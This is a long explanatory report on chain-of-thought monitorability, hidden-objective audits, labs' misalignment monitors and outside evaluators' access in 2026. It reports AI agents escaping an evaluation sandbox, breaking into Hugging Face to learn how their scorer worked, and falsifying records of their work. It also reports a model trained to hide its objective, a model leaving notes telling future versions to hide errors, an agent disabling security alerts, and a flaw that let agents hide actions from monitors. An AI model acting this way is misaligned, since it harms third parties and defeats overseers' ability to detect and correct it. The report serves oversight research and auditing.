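OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the fault had raised about deploying the models.

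### What OpenAI's evidence could not rule out

Redwood's remaining doubts are about very small effects in a very large training run. Two graders without access to the chain of thought might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ. OpenAI's comparison would then miss a grader that changed its verdict in 1% of cases because of what it had read. Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have covered ten trillion tokens, which gives

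10¹³ × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

on which the chain of thought could have changed the score without anyone noticing. That may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true amount but treats it as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell how reassuring the comparison is.

The monitorability score might also miss the change that matters most. In a scenario Redwood describes, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall. (Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the score would not change. OpenAI's staff told Redwood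 they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood put the chance that the grading had suppressed worrying statements of this kind at perhaps 3%.

Even then, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. Developers would mainly lose early evidence about the model's aims, which might have led them to investigate before any attempt.

Redwood's verdict depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. The conclusion looks very reasonable if the evidence that OpenAI did not share is as good as its staff believe, but Redwood finds the published evidence "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI chose what to report to reassure people. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, which made the review considerably easier.

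### Anthropic's similar incidents

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake. Redwood reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to graders in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This is more than five times the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the percentages don't measure how much pressure the graders put on the models' reasoning. A grader that sees the reasoning in 8% of episodes but ignores it does less harm than one that penalises it in 1.5%.

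The two companies also rely on the chain of thought to different degrees. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic's procedures but grants that Anthropic's risk report depended little on reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core part of the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). An equally serious fault would therefore weaken OpenAI's argument more than Anthropic's.

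The disclosure also affects how to interpret Anthropic's earlier results. In most of the turns where Mythos Preview showed clear signs of evaluation awareness, its text did not mention a test. The model may have had no need to mention it, or it may have learned not to from the exposed episodes. In either case, the activations show the unspoken awareness but not why the model left it out.

Other measurements can help test such an explanation. Anthropic examined whether its models would continue an attempt to undermine research. When Mythos Preview continued, its output failed to match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. All three models had the accidental exposure, so exposure alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The exposure could still have contributed if a more capable model learns more from the same pressure.

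Grading could affect a model even if no grader ever saw its own chain of thought, because developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on text from an affected model, for example, GPT-5.5 might have inherited some of that model's habits. Training that scores only the visible output can also change how a model reasons in writing. Redwood suspects that both of these effects could matter more than the accidental grading, and warns companies and activists against focusing on that one mistake.

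### The dispute over Astra's architecture

A similar problem arose in September 2026 over GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI had made the disputed change deliberately. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described *recurrent depth*, a technique that reportedly hides some of the model's reasoning.

Networks that use recurrent depth are called *looped transformers*. In a standard transformer, the usual design for a language model, each token passes through all the layers once. In a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times before the model produces the next token (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*). If an 80-layer network runs one 20-layer block four times, the longest calculation before the next token grows from 80 layers to 140. The number of weights stays the same,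 and the extra steps exist only as activations.

Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). He and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. The Information's article, as summarised by 董 in *OpenAI新模型"Astra"*, had apparently also said that OpenAI was reducing the number of loops to keep the chain of thought visible. The two sides therefore seem to have agreed that Astra used some looping and that OpenAI had restricted it, but they disagreed about how much it mattered.

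Outside tests support the claim that Astra can do a lot without writing its reasoning down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this by how long humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time without a chain of thought. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the set. AISI's estimate, from mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

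Astra did especially well on tasks that need many steps in sequence, which looping should help with, but better pretraining might have produced the same improvement. OpenAI would have to train otherwise similar models with and without the loops and test both to separate the two causes. When the dispute broke out, OpenAI had published neither such a comparison nor the number of loops, and Pachocki promised more detail about the architecture later. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

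Kahn found that several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. This objection would still be valid if Pachocki was right about Astra.

Redwood Research proposes that companies disclose *opaque serial depth*, roughly the longest sequence of calculations a model can perform without producing readable text, and that outside evaluators verify the figures. In the example above, the figure would rise from 80 to 140. Disclosing this figure would show how much unwritten reasoning the design allows without revealing the whole architecture. Tests of the model would still be needed to find out whether it has learned to use the extra depth for something like planning.

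### OpenAI's study of four influences

In November 2026 OpenAI published a broader study of how training affects monitorability. It examined four influences and used two indirect measures: a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and its controllability.

| Influence | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
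| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase controllability |

OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. It calls both measures imperfect. One reason, the Russian business magazine Инк notes, is that in some tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

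The study also helps clarify OpenAI's earlier statement that architecture changes did not cause Astra's rise in controllability. The statement may well be correct, but looping could still have made Astra harder to monitor by improving what it can do without writing out its reasoning.

The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to predict from a training record, because this training lowered controllability in OpenAI's March study but can raise it according to the November one. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* offers a partial explanation. In tests across several model families, early reinforcement learning with automatic checks sometimes improved monitorability, but the improvement depended strongly on the training data, particularly its diversity and whether it included instruction-following examples. A record that mentions only "reinforcement learning" is therefore too vague to show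 even the direction of the effect.

Grading the chain of thought doesn't always make it less informative either. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning C carries information about its output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a question has four equally likely answers, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. Reasoning that makes the answer certain scores 2, and irrelevant reasoning scores 0. Training with this reward improved monitorability in all three models whose chain of thought had become less monitorable through earlier training. In models without that problem, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses.

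However, a made-up argument for answer B predicts B as well as an honest admission that a hint suggested it, so both could earn the full 2 bits of reward. An auditor would still have to plant hints and check whether the model mentions them.

Outsiders can do little of this checking without results from the developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies let third parties read the chain of thought and publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought improves detection. None of the three companies it examined (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) disclosed all four.

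### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

In these cases, nobody knows for certain what the model learned. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find it.

Researchers trained a model to seek high scores from *reward models*, the systems that rate answers during reinforcement learning, by exploiting supposed errors in those systems. They invented 52 errors, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They first trained the model on synthetic documents that described the errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

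Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what objective the researchers had planted. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data.

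These methods can support one another. An auditor might notice that the model puts chocolate in unsuitable recipes, use a sparse autoencoder to see which concepts are active when it does, then search the training data for those concepts. Finding a document about errors in reward models would explain both the odd recipes and the active concepts.

The experiment is good evidence that a team with extensive access can find a planted objective, even one that the model conceals. It is much weaker evidence about the separate value of weights and data, because no team had one without the other. There were also only four teams, so if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill.

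The training data was also unusually helpful, because it contained documents that explicitly described the errors the model had learned to exploit. An auditor who searched it for "reward model" could get almost directly to the explanation. In the owl experiment, a search for "owl" would have found nothing.

The later test of natural language autoencoders comes closer to isolating the value of internal states, because its automated auditors sometimes found the same kind of objective without the training data. Their low success rate doesn't show how much the data would have helped, because they differed from the human teams in far more than what they had access to. A better-controlled experiment would give some auditors only the weights, some only the data, some both and some neither, with several teams in each group and a variety of planted objectives.

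*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, covers a variety of objectives but lacks the four-way comparison of access. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator examined the models with different sets of tools and did best with black-box tools that use other models to generate varied prompts. Tools for reading internal states helped in some cases, but several tools that performed well on their own did not make the investigator more successful. This weakens the general claim that white-box access guarantees a better audit. An investigator also has to know which internal states to read and how to use the results.

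The benchmark also showed that how a model acquired its hidden behaviour affects how likely an audit is to find it. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and training models more strongly not to confess made audits harder still. When an audit finds nothing, an outsider therefore needs to know something about the model's training to judge how likely the audit was to find a hidden behaviour if there was one.

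The table applies this to four questions an auditor might ask.

| Audit question | Training information alone | Internal states alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we trust a detector's clean result? | Whether training rewarded clean results, if the records cover every grader | Whether the detector responds to known examples, but not why a new result is clean | How much weight the result deserves, and whether any training pressure changed the properties tested |
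| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Suspicious documents and exploitable rewards, but not whether the model learned from them | Signs of an unexpected aim, often without its origin | An explanation that the data suggests and the activations support. A failed search still doesn't prove that no objective exists |
| Can the model plan something harmful without writing it down? | The depth of calculation that the design allows | Signs of unwritten planning in the sessions examined | Whether the model uses the depth available to it in the cases tested, but not every plan it could make |
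| Why did the coding agent falsely report that its tests had passed? | Whether training rewarded such reports | Whether the model represented the tests as having failed in this session | A likely cause of the tendency and of this report. Confirming it would take retraining with a different reward |

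## What is recorded from systems in use, and who is told

The auditors in those experiments could run their models as often as they liked, but someone investigating a model in ordinary use has to work from whatever records its operator kept.

### The records that one request leaves

Suppose the programmer's employer buys the coding agent from a *provider*, the company that runs the model on its own computers. The programmer types her request. The agent's software adds the system prompt and some files and sends everything to the provider. The model writes some reasoning and a command for the software to run. The software runs the command on the employer's machines and returns the result, and this repeats until the model writes its report. Meanwhile a probe may score the model's activations, and a high score may set off an alert.

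| Record | Provider | Employer | Programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Yes, unless the contract forbids keeping it | Yes, if it keeps logs | Her own messages and files, often not the system prompt |
| Output | Yes, with the same exception | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls and results | Whatever passes through the model | Yes, and the effects on its own machines | Usually |
| Raw reasoning text | Yes, with the same exception | Usually a summary or nothing | Usually a summary or nothing |
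| Activations | Could keep them, normally discards them | No | No |
| Probe scores | Yes | No | No |
| Alerts | Yes | Some | Sometimes, for example when the system pauses her session |

Regulators normally receive none of these records. They rely on what a company reports, sometimes under a legal duty, or on what they demand in an investigation.

Activations take up far more space than text. The 80-layer model in the earlier example produces about 1.3 megabytes of them per token, so a session of 10,000 tokens would fill 13 gigabytes, while its text would fit into about 40 kilobytes. The provider can recompute the activations later from the text and the weights, but not if it has had to delete the text. The employer may still have its own copy of the session, but it doesn't have the weights and probably lacks the raw reasoning, which was part of the model's input. Nobody may then be able to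 reconstruct what happened inside the model, even if both companies want to.

### What OpenAI's monitors produce

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a monitoring system with four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains what each one does:

- Activation probes screen the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms in return.
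- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- An investigating agent examines flagged cases in more detail and reconstructs the sequence of events.
- For sensitive internal work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence, and decides whether to alert a person.

High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. By then the evidence is mostly text and logs, because probe scores are mainly used to select sessions for closer reading.

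OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This sample can reveal that the probes are failing repeatedly, though it would probably not include a single bad session that they missed. If they missed 60, the chance that at least one reached the reviewer would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

Other companies use probes on live traffic. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, compares two systems from January 2026. Anthropic's probes read all layers of the network and cover the prompt and the answer, while Google DeepMind's read one middle layer and cover only the prompt. Both systems look for people misusing a model, not for a model acting against its instructions.

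OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system on records of its worst known incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models running under reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The Spanish-language site Diario TI notes in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour through the expanded system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face.

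In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off. OpenAI says the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

All of these figures come from OpenAI, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI knew what the monitors were supposed to find in the July records. The alert was a real test, but it is one case, and an escape that the monitors missed would not appear in such an account. OpenAI's post gives no detection rates. The September case is also weak evidence about reading activations, because frontier training runs skip the probes and go directly to the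 reviewer model, so the alert probably came from the agent's text and actions.

When a monitor flags a training attempt, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in training. It does this to avoid the risk raised by its earlier accidental grading of the chain of thought.

### What the Hugging Face records revealed

OpenAI also let three outsiders read records of the July incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board OpenAI had never authorised, and on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

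These records showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning showed that they believed the evaluation's scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check. A log of commands alone would have shown the break-in, but it might not have shown whether the agents were trying to learn about the scorer or steal the answers.

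The reasoning also showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent decided not to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the forum version of the report, paraphrases that agent's reasoning as calling the activity malicious. As with the coding agent's false report, the right remedy depends on whether the agent recognised what it was doing.

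Agents had researched ways to tamper with the records of their own work, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An investigator can detect such changes more easily with a second record that the agent cannot access, such as a network log. The datasets were also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity.

### What six days on site allowed

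OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. They had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so it invited them back for two days to answer them and allow more experiments. After their second report noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts and another two days. The extra time let them correct at least one misunderstanding. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but it was an agent's name.

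The three investigators had six days, so to read every transcript, each would have had to finish about 72 a day. Because the transcripts were also extremely long, the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents. They used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for this but accepted no payment.

Greenblatt later described the AI agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. In a thread archived by the newsletter The Code, one of the investigators wrote that they had assumed the AIs helping them would not try to sabotage the work, because they had no strong reason to believe otherwise. He thought they had reached a pretty good overall understanding of how the agents reasoned on some important topics. Errors in individual summaries matter less for such general findings than for a claim about what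 one agent did at a given moment, which someone should check against the transcript.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of the drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the forum version called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

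### What METR wants from training records

The transcripts could show how the attack developed but not how training had made the models inclined to cheat so persistently. The investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's planned remedies.

METR has since proposed what a fuller investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. It should then look for the cause:

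- Did particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned remedies reliably address the cause?

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR would also interview employees. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

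To find out what caused the behaviour, investigators would need the reward rules, scored training attempts and checkpoints from before and after it appeared. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it tracks misalignment flags across the steps of reinforcement learning. If flags for unauthorised access rose sharply at one step, investigators could look for a possible cause in the tasks and rewards used just before it.

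OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning and evaluation among the company's responses. Outsiders cannot judge whether these changes address the cause without knowing what training previously rewarded. Apollo Research may be able to investigate such questions, because its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI covers flagged behaviours and records of training interventions, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

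The public mostly learns of smaller incidents when a developer chooses to disclose them. OpenAI published six cases in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its voluntary disclosure policy. In one case disclosed under this policy, a user had told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Someone who saw only that the alerts had stopped might have thought the agent was trying to escape supervision.

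### Customers of closed models

A closed model is one whose weights the provider does not release. Its customers cannot inspect its activations, so they depend on the provider to inspect them and report what it finds.

OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring on some outside use of its most capable models. Its human reviewers do not routinely see flagged cases. Where automatic intervention is available, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team. The business receives the warning without the measurement behind it. It can work out what share of the warnings are right by reading the flagged sessions. It would have to check a random sample of unflagged sessions to estimate how many problems the monitors miss, and it would find only problems visible in the text.

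Customers can also run their own monitors. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* describes a system that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions and can also use safety signals from OpenAI. Snowflake reports that adding context made detection more accurate, but it was testing its own product. These systems focus on dangerous or unauthorised actions, so an ordinary false report about two failing tests might not trigger any of them.

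If the employer ran an open-weight model itself, its engineers could record the activations as the agent wrote "passed", apply a probe for failed tests, and repeat the session months later with the same weights. They would first need labelled examples to train the probe, suitable hardware, and someone who could tell a meaningful reading from a false alarm. The employer would also have to replace the provider's monitoring and might have to accept a less capable model. If it rented an open-weight model from a hosting company instead, it could lose these options, because the host might return only text.

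### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

Much of this work is possible only if someone keeps the text of sessions. Keeping it also helps with monitoring, because an attacker can divide a harmful task into requests that each look innocent, and a filter that examines one request at a time may miss the attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

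Developers also study stored conversations to find faults in their models. In January 2026 OpenAI described how its models search old ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then assess whether ChatGPT caused this by misbehaving. OpenAI uses only conversations from users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models. It also takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue them to compare the models' behaviour.

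The same logs may contain unreleased source code, medical questions or a company's legal problems. Stored copies can leak, employees can misuse them, and courts can order companies to hand them over. Removing names helps, but the details of an unusual illness or a small company's finances may still identify the person or company. Some business customers therefore insist on *zero data retention*, an agreement that the provider will not store their inputs and outputs. OpenAI honors such agreements in its external monitoring, which can leave it with less context for judging an agent's actions.

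Anthropic offers a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems can read the conversations and look for patterns across many requests, but staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read them, and Anthropic says it does not train models on them. When the system finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm, the case's status and the reference numbers of the relevant transcripts. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reads those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which receives only data about the monitoring.

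This gives customers much more control over their data, but it also prevents Anthropic's staff from checking an alert against the conversation that caused it. They have to rely on the customer's report, even if the suspected misuse came from within the customer's organisation. An outside investigator could not get the transcripts from Anthropic either. For an operation that affected 50 customers, the investigator might need permission from all 50, and any of them might already have deleted its logs.

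## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

When a developer lets outsiders examine a model directly, a private contract usually sets what they can see, how long they have and what they may publish. The terms differ widely, and the public rarely sees them in full. Two papers from January 2026 propose scales for comparing these arrangements, one ranking the access an evaluator receives and the other ranking how much confidence the evaluator's conclusions deserve.

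### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. Their access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine all three, and each level includes everything in the previous one.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Querying the model, its checkpoints and versions without training to refuse harmful requests; raw chain of thought; switching safety filters on or off | Token probabilities; control over sampling; fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; the safety filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses; direct tests of the safety filters |
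| Training data | Topics and sources left out; topics with both harmless and dangerous uses that were left in; subjects covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the datasets; how the developer selected and filtered them |
| The developer's own tests | Brief statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
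| Deployment and safeguards | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions; the safeguards and how well they perform | Tool configurations and sampling settings | Design of the agent software; filter thresholds; rules on which employees can use the model |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when, for example, the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They believe the levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, and that companies could already provide AL2.

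AL2 adds nothing about training data because Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given evaluators more than AL1 requires. Activations appear only at AL3, although the paper's definition of grey-box access includes some of them. An evaluator therefore needs AL3 access to get either detailed training records or the model's internal state. The table lists no reward rules or scored training attempts at any level, so even an evaluator with everything in it might not be able to tell whether training had rewarded the coding agent's false report.

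Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. If a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 900 of them to estimate that rate to within three percentage points. One who also sees token probabilities can read the 30% from a single run, provided the model answers without reasoning first.

Other substitutions don't work. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) is very hard to find by questioning the model, even for someone who has the full dataset. Extra documents are also of little use to evaluators who don't have time to read them.

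### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, classify audits by how much an outsider still has to take on trust. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- *AAL-1* is an audit of a particular system over a limited period. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
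- *AAL-2* gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- *AAL-3* leaves still fewer assumptions unchecked. They consider it not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.
- *AAL-4* is continuous, and the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

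Deep access to one model does not guarantee a high level of assurance. An evaluator might have AL3 access to a model that is about to be released but learn nothing about a more capable one that employees already use. The company might also leave out an unfavourable document. To reduce such gaps, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and see records of how the company makes decisions and allocates computing power, none of which the access levels include.

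They also set conditions for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would keep companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public might get a redacted version.

### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

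Evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. In 2026, Apollo Research had two days with GPT-6 Astra's visible chain of thought. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

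In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards;
- access to the raw chain of thought;
- a guide for setting up the software that runs OpenAI's coding agent;
- updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had developed for an earlier risk report.

This access is close to AL1, since the list includes no activations or training data. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers know that OpenAI could have asked for changes, but not whether it did.

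The following month, Apollo Research compared Sol with other recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints from before its release. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. This kind of comparison would miss a fault that all the models shared.

METR and Redwood Research tried an arrangement with deeper access from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The two could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

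They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Although the pilot lasted only 16 weekdays, it is among the best evidence that access to code and staff can reveal faults a developer has missed.

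The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took place at about the same time, on narrower terms. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. The investigators could read what the model had written but could not rerun it under changed conditions to test their explanations of its behaviour.

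### The September pledges and the November agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded* evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer for a period. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". That same month, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models for safety risks. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* says the idea came from Anthropic but OpenAI seems to have been first to put it into practice.

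Until then, companies had mostly called in outsiders after post-training, shortly before a launch. By that stage, a model may have been behaving in troubling ways for months while employees used it. For example, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider who saw only the finished model could not have found out when this started or what the model was being rewarded for at the time.

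The table draws on OpenAI's and the assessors' own statements, many of them as quoted by thezvi.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | What misaligned behaviour occurs in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that existing tests missed? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests after training? | What can model internals reveal about problems during training? |
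| Training records | Selected checkpoints, relevant code and datasets, rewards, available reasoning, records of training interventions | Checkpoints and sampled training and test attempts from that run | The alignment tests, their results and supporting data on model behaviour | Training runs that Goodfire monitors |
| Other internal access | Selected unreleased models, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Misalignment monitoring records for the run | Selected unreleased models, safety case documents, approved researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
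| Duration | Six people for four months | None given in OpenAI's summary | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | None given in OpenAI's summary |
| Publication | Two public reports, subject to redaction | None given in OpenAI's summary | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's access to rewards goes further than anything in Charnock and colleagues' three levels. Its team of six can also put in about 500 working days over four months, compared with 18 for the three Hugging Face investigators over six days. But the contract restricts this access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods.

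METR may choose its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but have not yet settled its scope.

Of the four assessors, only Goodfire is described as working mainly on model internals, and it reports mainly to OpenAI. If it found an unexpected pattern in the activations, Apollo or METR might have the training records needed to trace the cause, so it matters a great deal whether the assessors may share findings with each other. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. The refusal suggests some independence, but readers should know about such ties, as Brundage and colleagues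 recommend.

### Who decides what the public reads

Apollo Research negotiated the most detailed publication terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. METR and Redwood had less freedom in the summer. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

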